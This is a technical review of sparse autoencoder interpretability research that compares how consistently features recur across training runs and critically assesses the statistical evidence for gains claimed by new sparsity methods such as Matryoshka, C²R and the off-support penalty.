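Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, and that TopK and BatchTopK scored highest of seven sparsity methods. Paulo and Belrose, however, had found less overlap for TopK than for ReLU and Gated SAEs. The two studies used different measures, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its highest PW-MCC. Many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were also rarely active, which lowered the average, so it is unclear which method is the most consistent in general.

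Song and colleagues also tested whether similar directions get similar descriptions. They matched the features of two TopK SAEs, had a language model describe each feature, and had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10, for 20 sampled pairs in each range:

| Similarity of directions | Feature pairs | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
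| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

So a recurring direction tends to keep its description, but the description may still be wrong. Two copies of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles could both get the description "Socrates". Song and colleagues stress that consistency doesn't guarantee interpretability.

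Recurrence also depends on how often a feature fires. In the same SAEs, the average similarity of matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. If frequent features are also easier to describe, frequency could explain part of the link between recurrence and detection scores.

### Unstable features in shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About half of the features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable (the paper's tables differ slightly for the same setting). More training did not remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

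Perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

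But the unstable features do share structure across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs describe the same region of activation space with different directions. They found that the main dimensions of one run's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs well. This is limited evidence because the region is large. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500 out of 768, and a random subspace of that size would already capture around 60% of the variance. A second test is more convincing. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did almost as well on another, with an F1 of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable.

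Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether shared regions could cause instability by building a synthetic model with 80 true features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first group in nearly every run, but features in the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. This shows that shared regions can cause instability, although the researchers do not claim that they account for every unstable feature in a real model.

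### Recurrence and single meanings

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though detection scores could still be high. In the abstract of the conference version, they recommend stability as "a practical faithfulness filter". They also built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often, and its average interpretability score was 0.850, against 0.818 for an ordinary one. They compared only one SAE of each kind, so the difference could partly reflect chance variation in training.

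A feature that recurs in every run can still have two meanings. All the runs minimise the same loss on the same data, so the same error can appear in all of them. For example, if two concepts always occur together, the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents both, whatever the starting weights.

A feature that appears in only one run can likewise have a single meaning. One run might learn separate features for the French language and for legal text, while another learns a single feature for French legal text. Each feature responds to one concept if the list of concepts includes all three, but some would have no close match in the other run. Song and colleagues report a synthetic case that may be similar. With 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, GT-MCC was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, which they attribute to different runs learning different but equally good versions of the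 same feature. However, GT-MCC covers only the 80 best matches, while PW-MCC covers all 160 features, so poor features among the other 80 could also explain the lower PW-MCC. In the synthetic model with the shared plane, the features that failed to recur did match the true features poorly. A feature's failure to recur is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but not enough to call it polysemantic.

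## Whether the gains of new sparsity methods survive

Researchers who propose a new sparsity method usually train some SAEs with it and others with established methods, score them all, and report the difference. That difference can come from the sparsity method, but it can also come from random variation between training runs, the number of features active on each input, how carefully the researchers tuned the settings, and which features they scored. Most published gains in interpretability are small enough for these other causes to matter.

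### What designers have reported

The broadest comparison is the March 2025 release of *SAEBench*. Its team trained SAEs with seven methods (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka) on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs did best. The announcement says they performed best on five of eight measures but names only four (TPP, SCR, causal editing and absorption), and automated interpretability is not among them. It calls their sparse probing results "near best". The team often found it hard to tell the other new methods apart.

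Two of those four wins, the ones on TPP and SCR, are weak evidence. Chanin advises against using either metric at all, partly because both can get worse as an SAE trains. Chanin followed four SAEs through training. TPP fell in all four when the test removed 50 or more features, and SCR at its usual setting fell in two.

*SAEBench* reported in December 2024 that ReLU SAEs suffered less from absorption than other kinds, but it later reversed this finding. After the team improved its training procedure for ReLU SAEs, they had the most absorption. The team believes the earlier result arose because many features in the old ReLU SAEs never activated. A comparison between sparsity methods can therefore depend on how well one of them was trained.

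*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan et al., 2025) divides a large SAE into many small ones, called experts. For each input, its Scale SAE selects two, four or eight experts, whereas a Switch SAE selects only one. The Scale SAE then keeps only the strongest activations across the selected experts' features. It also amplifies the differences between the encoder weights of features in the same expert, so that the features respond less alike. On GPT-2 activations, it got higher automated interpretability scores than TopK, Gated and Switch SAEs at every level of activation strength.

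Xu and colleagues compared the Scale SAE with much smaller TopK and Gated SAEs. They gave every SAE the same amount of computation per input, which left the Scale SAE with 24,576 features and the TopK and Gated SAEs with 768. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional activations, so if they used that version, the TopK and Gated SAEs had only one feature per dimension and no room to separate concepts in superposition. The result may be useful to someone with a fixed computing budget, but it doesn't show that Scale SAEs have cleaner features than ordinary SAEs of the same size. The Switch SAE also had 24,576 features, so the comparison with it is more informative.

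C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty to BatchTopK to stop an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. It pairs each feature with the one most similar in direction and penalises the pair according to their similarity and the size of each feature's activations across a batch of inputs. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 in two texts. A single feature that covers both has size √2 ≈ 1.41, while two features that cover one text each have sizes that add up to 2. The penalty therefore favours a single feature, whereas the ordinary L1 penalty is 2 in both cases.

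Jin and colleagues scored 128 features from each SAE and found that C²R did not significantly affect automated interpretability, although their abstract says it "enhances latent interpretability". C²R did reduce feature absorption and make feature directions more distinct, and those gains held across five training seeds.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested two penalties for TopK SAEs on image models. In an ordinary TopK SAE, nothing in the loss stops the discarded activations from being large. The off-support penalty is the sum of these discarded activations, so it pushes features to respond only where they are among the strongest. The ratio penalty divides the sum of all activations by the square root of their summed squares, before any are discarded:

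$$R = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

Four activations of 1 give a ratio of 4/2 = 2. One activation of 1 and three of 0.1 give 1.3/√1.03 ≈ 1.28. Minimising the ratio therefore concentrates the activation on fewer features. Both penalties ignore features that TopK never selects in the current batch, because penalising them could switch them off permanently.

The table summarises the results for interpretability.

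| Study | Method | Size of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* | Matryoshka and six others | Two models, three dictionary sizes, six sparsity levels | Matryoshka best on four measures, not including automated interpretability |
| Xu and colleagues | Scale SAE | 24,576 features, against 768 for TopK and Gated | Higher automated scores at every activation level |
| Jin and colleagues | C²R | 128 scored features per SAE, four sparsity levels | No significant change in automated scores |
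| Jacquier and colleagues | Off-support penalty | 8,192 features, three training seeds, 18 settings | MonoSemanticity score higher by 0.008 to 0.128 |
| Jacquier and colleagues | Ratio penalty | The same | Change of −0.001 to +0.076 |

### A gain in all 18 settings

The off-support penalty has the most consistent record. Jacquier and colleagues tested it with three image models, two datasets and three values of *k*, and the average MonoSemanticity score rose in all 18 settings, with a median gain of about 0.03. The settings overlap, but if the penalty had no effect, even the six pairs of image model and dataset would all show a gain by chance only once in 64 times. SAEs trained with the penalty on one dataset also kept their advantage in nearly every case when tested on the other.

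Sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain from the off-support penalty. Lower values of *k* give higher MonoSemanticity scores, so the penalty could raise the score simply by leaving fewer features active, but that should make reconstruction worse. With CLIP activations from ImageNet, ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.498 at *k* = 32 and 0.464 at *k* = 64, and explained 78% and 82% of the variance respectively. With the penalty, the SAE at *k* = 64 scored 0.505 and still explained 82%.

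Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to raise the MonoSemanticity score as much as possible without harming reconstruction. Because they used separate validation images and the score changed smoothly with penalty strength, a lucky setting is unlikely to explain the gains. But they compared the new SAEs on the same score they had optimised them for. This is a problem because Klotz and colleagues found that the average of this score hardly distinguishes a trained SAE from an untrained one.

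As a check, they measured class purity, the share of the images activating a feature that belong to its most common ImageNet class. The off-support penalty raised average purity for every image model and every *k*, by 0.014 to 0.140. However, class purity depends heavily on how often a feature fires. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. With 8,192 features and 32 active per image, the average feature fires on about 195 images. A feature that fires that often can't have a purity above 50/195 ≈ 26%, however clear its meaning, while one that fires on 50 images can reach 100%.

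A penalty that makes some features rarer and others more common could raise average purity without making any feature more monosemantic. Comparing features that fire equally often would control for this.

### Differences between methods or between experiments

Van der Ben and colleagues tested directly how much the sparsity method matters for automated scores. They compared one BatchTopK, one Matryoshka and one ReLU SAE for each of two language models, keeping the corpus, explainer and scorer the same. The average scores were as follows:

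| Model | Sparsity method | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.554 | 0.613 |
| Pythia | Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.546 | 0.622 |
| Pythia | ReLU | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.545 | 0.633 |
| Apertus | BatchTopK | 0.508 | 0.700 | 0.523 | 0.623 |
| Apertus | Matryoshka | 0.675 | 0.619 | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| Apertus | ReLU | 0.637 | 0.618 | 0.527 | 0.554 |

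On all four scores, the best method differs between the two models. On Apertus, BatchTopK is clearly the best on detection and the worst on simulation, so a designer who reported only one of these scores could present it as a success or a failure, depending on which they chose.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices in the scoring pipeline matter more than the sparsity method. They report in the main text that the sparsity method accounts for at most 11% of the variance in any score, but in the appendix they give 15% for detection on Apertus (95% interval 9 to 23%) and 3% or less everywhere else. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the sparsity method alone against the combined variance from four other sources (corpus, draw, explainer and wording).

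A small share of the variance is also compatible with a real difference in averages. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. If half of the scores come from each of two methods, the choice of method accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

By convention, *d* = 0.8 is a large effect, yet it accounts for only 14% of the variance. Suppose two methods differ by 0.03 and feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then *d* is 0.2, and the choice of method accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores. With 1,000 features per SAE, the difference would still be 4.5 times its standard error.

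The paper describes all the effects on Apertus as small, but its published averages show a larger one for detection. BatchTopK leads Matryoshka by 0.081, which is a *d* of about 0.7 given the reported standard deviations of 0.152 and 0.055. The lead is at least five times its standard error even if the averages cover only 100 features, the smallest sample in the study.

However, the sparsity method may not be responsible for the gain. The same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, averaged 0.617 on detection in the explainer experiment and 0.703 in the paraphrase experiment. That difference of 0.086 can't come from the sparsity method, and it is slightly larger than the method's supposed effect. The SAE's simulation scores also differed, with 0.672 in one experiment and 0.492 in the other.

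The experiments may have differed in how many activating texts a feature needed, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the differences between BatchTopK and the other methods on Apertus are not evidence for or against any sparsity method.

The Apertus SAEs also differed greatly in sparsity. BatchTopK and Matryoshka kept about 160 features active. The reported sparsity of the ReLU SAE implies about 4,100 active features, roughly the number of dimensions in the activations, but its average detection score was almost identical to Matryoshka's (0.618 and 0.619). Either having 25 times as many active features made no difference to how describable they were, or this version of detection is too insensitive to show the difference.

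### Four SAEs through training

Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly as they trained. One panel had four SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 33,000 features. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with one of each type using 50 active features and the other using 100. Chanin computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each measure. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores, and the noise is the standard deviation of the checkpoint-to-checkpoint fluctuations around each SAE's smooth trend.

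Automated interpretability had a ratio of 1.8. The best probing test reached 5 to 7, and reconstruction error reached 14. For the measures with low ratios, including automated interpretability, Chanin writes that choosing a winner from one checkpoint is "roughly a coin flip". For a ratio of 1.8 this is too pessimistic. If the SAEs' averages and the noise are both normally distributed, the chance that one checkpoint ranks two SAEs correctly is

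$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\text{signal-to-noise ratio})$$

This gives automated interpretability about an 84% chance of ranking two finished SAEs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin flip. But ranking two methods is harder than ranking two finished SAEs. Chanin trained each SAE in this panel only once, so part of the signal may come from luck in training. The number of active features also varied along with the method.

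### Training seeds and small changes

A second panel tested whether the measures could separate real differences between variants from random variation in training. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka, which differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, with three seeds each. For every measure, Chanin divided the variation in scores into three parts: between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. If the variants' share exceeded 20%, Chanin counted the measure as reliably separating them from chance. Only seven of 34 measures passed: four measures of reconstruction and dictionary use, two probing measures and one part of causal editing.

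Automated interpretability did not pass. Variants accounted for 16% of the variation in its scores, seeds for 11% and checkpoints for 72%. Chanin calls a variant share between 10 and 20% weak evidence that the variants differ.

Chanin set the threshold of 20% by simulating scores with independent noise. But the nine checkpoints of a run share a training seed, so their errors may not be independent. A stricter test compares variants with seeds. If the variants were all equally good, the variance of their averages over three seeds would be about a third of the variance between seeds. For automated interpretability, the ratio to this expected value is

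$$F = \frac{3 \times 0.16}{0.11} \approx 4.4$$

The usual 5% limit for four variants with three seeds each is 4.07, so the result is borderline. The causal editing measure passed Chanin's threshold but would fail this one, with a ratio of 2.9. The two probing measures have ratios of 8 and 10 and would still pass.

Automated scores ranked the four variants fairly consistently from seed to seed, with an average correlation of 0.67. Random rankings would give an average of zero with a standard deviation of 0.33. The variants may well differ slightly, but the experiment is too small to establish that.

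These variants were also deliberately similar. When Chanin compared the more varied SAEs of the first panel, the benchmark's measures broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.44. Among these variants, the average correlation was 0.08. If a designer makes a small change and reports several scores, different versions will probably come out best on different scores.

### How large a gain needs to be

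Errors enter a comparison at three levels. Suppose researchers train $S$ SAEs with each method, score $F$ features from each SAE, and use $D$ draws of texts per feature. The variance of a method's average score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{SF} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SFD}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the spread between training seeds, $\sigma_f$ is the spread of stable differences between features, and $\sigma_e$ is the error of one draw. The difference between two methods has variance $2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$, so a difference smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})}$ is within the 95% margin of error.

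Scoring more features reduces the second and third terms, while scoring the same features on more draws reduces only the third. When comparing averages with a fixed number of tests, it is therefore better to score new features than to rescore the same ones. Only more training runs reduce the first term.

The table uses an assumed spread of 0.15 between individual scores, including the error of a single draw. This is near the top of the range for detection in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, about 0.05 to 0.16. The table gives the smallest difference that would exceed the 95% error, first with no spread between training seeds and then with a hypothetical spread of 0.01.

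| Training seeds per method | Features per SAE | No spread between seeds | Spread of 0.01 between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 125 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

With one training run per method and a seed spread of 0.01, scoring more features cannot bring the limit below 0.028. Spreading the same 1,000 feature scores over eight training runs nearly halves the limit, from 0.031 to 0.016. The extra training is practical for small SAEs. Those in Chanin's panel of variants took about three hours each on one GPU, so eight runs of each of two methods would take about 48 hours.

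These limits are optimistic in two ways. First, they assume that researchers know the spread between seeds, but estimating it from a few runs increases the error. With five runs per method and 1,000 features, for instance, the limit rises from 0.014 to about 0.016. Second, researchers would detect a true difference exactly at the limit only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the limit.

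C²R's report of "no significant effect" doesn't establish that it preserves interpretability. With 128 features and a spread of 0.15 in their scores, a single pair of SAEs could differ by 0.03 without the difference being significant. If the spread were 0.06, the largest nonsignificant difference would be about 0.015, and the claim would be more convincing.

The image results could still reflect lucky training runs. A lucky sample of features is not a concern, because Jacquier and colleagues averaged the MonoSemanticity score over whole dictionaries. If the spread between seeds were 0.01 and they had to estimate it from three runs per method, a gain in a single setting would have to be about 0.023 to be distinguishable from training luck. The off-support penalty's gain exceeds this in 13 of 18 settings, but the ratio penalty's gain does in only five, all with the same image model.

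### Matching, blinding and multiple scores

Researchers should compare SAEs at the same measured L0, or train each method at several sparsity levels and compare the resulting curves. Setting the same penalty strength isn't enough, since the same value can produce very different sparsity in different methods. More training runs can't correct a difference in sparsity either, because it would appear in every run. *SAEBench* warns that its plots of performance against dictionary size are not suited to comparing methods, because the methods had different ranges of L0.

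Dictionary size, training data and tuning effort should also be the same for both methods. If designers try five penalty strengths for the new method, they should try five settings for the established one. Otherwise part of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

Blinding is simple for human raters. Someone else shuffles the features from both SAEs and removes anything that identifies the method, much as Elhage and colleagues did when they compared activation functions. A language model that receives only texts and descriptions is already blind to the method, but the researchers are not. They can guard against bias by fixing the rules for selecting features and the main score before they see any results.

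It also helps to score both SAEs in the same session, with the same texts and the same version of the scorer. In van der Ben and colleagues' draw experiment, something changed the simulation scores of all features at once. Much of such a change cancels out in the difference between two SAEs if it affects both, but none of it does if researchers take the old SAE's result from an earlier paper.

Reporting many scores also makes a false positive more likely. With 34 independent measures and no real differences, there is an 83% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.15% for 34 tests. Automated interpretability in Chanin's panel of variants would clearly miss that threshold. The correction is stricter than necessary when measures are related, as many of these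 are, so choosing one main score in advance is usually better.

### Which claims hold up

The off-support penalty's effect on the MonoSemanticity score is well supported, because it appeared with every image model, both datasets and every sparsity level. The evidence that C²R reduces absorption is also good, since it did so over five training seeds and on two larger language models. Two groups, the *SAEBench* team and Jin and colleagues, found low absorption in Matryoshka SAEs. However, absorption isn't evidence that a feature has a second meaning.

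We don't yet know whether the off-support penalty makes features more monosemantic. Jacquier and colleagues would need to show that the gain remains among features that fire equally often, preferably on a test that untrained SAEs fail, such as the edited images of Klotz and colleagues. It is also unclear whether the Scale SAE outperforms the Switch SAE. The useful next step would be to train each several times at the same L0 and report the size of the lead and its error.

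It is also unclear whether the established methods differ in automated interpretability. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not prove that no architectural differences exist". To show that two methods are practically equivalent, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, say 0.02, and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.02 and 0.02. That is impossible with one SAE per method and a spread of 0.01 across seeds, because the interval would extend at least 0.028 on each side of the estimate.

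The *SAEBench* team's own later results overturned its finding that ReLU SAEs have less absorption. In van der Ben and colleagues' averages, whether BatchTopK or Matryoshka features are more interpretable depends on the score and the language model, which contradicts any general claim that one type is more interpretable. The evidence doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' statement that C²R enhances interpretability in the same way, but their own automated scores don't support it.
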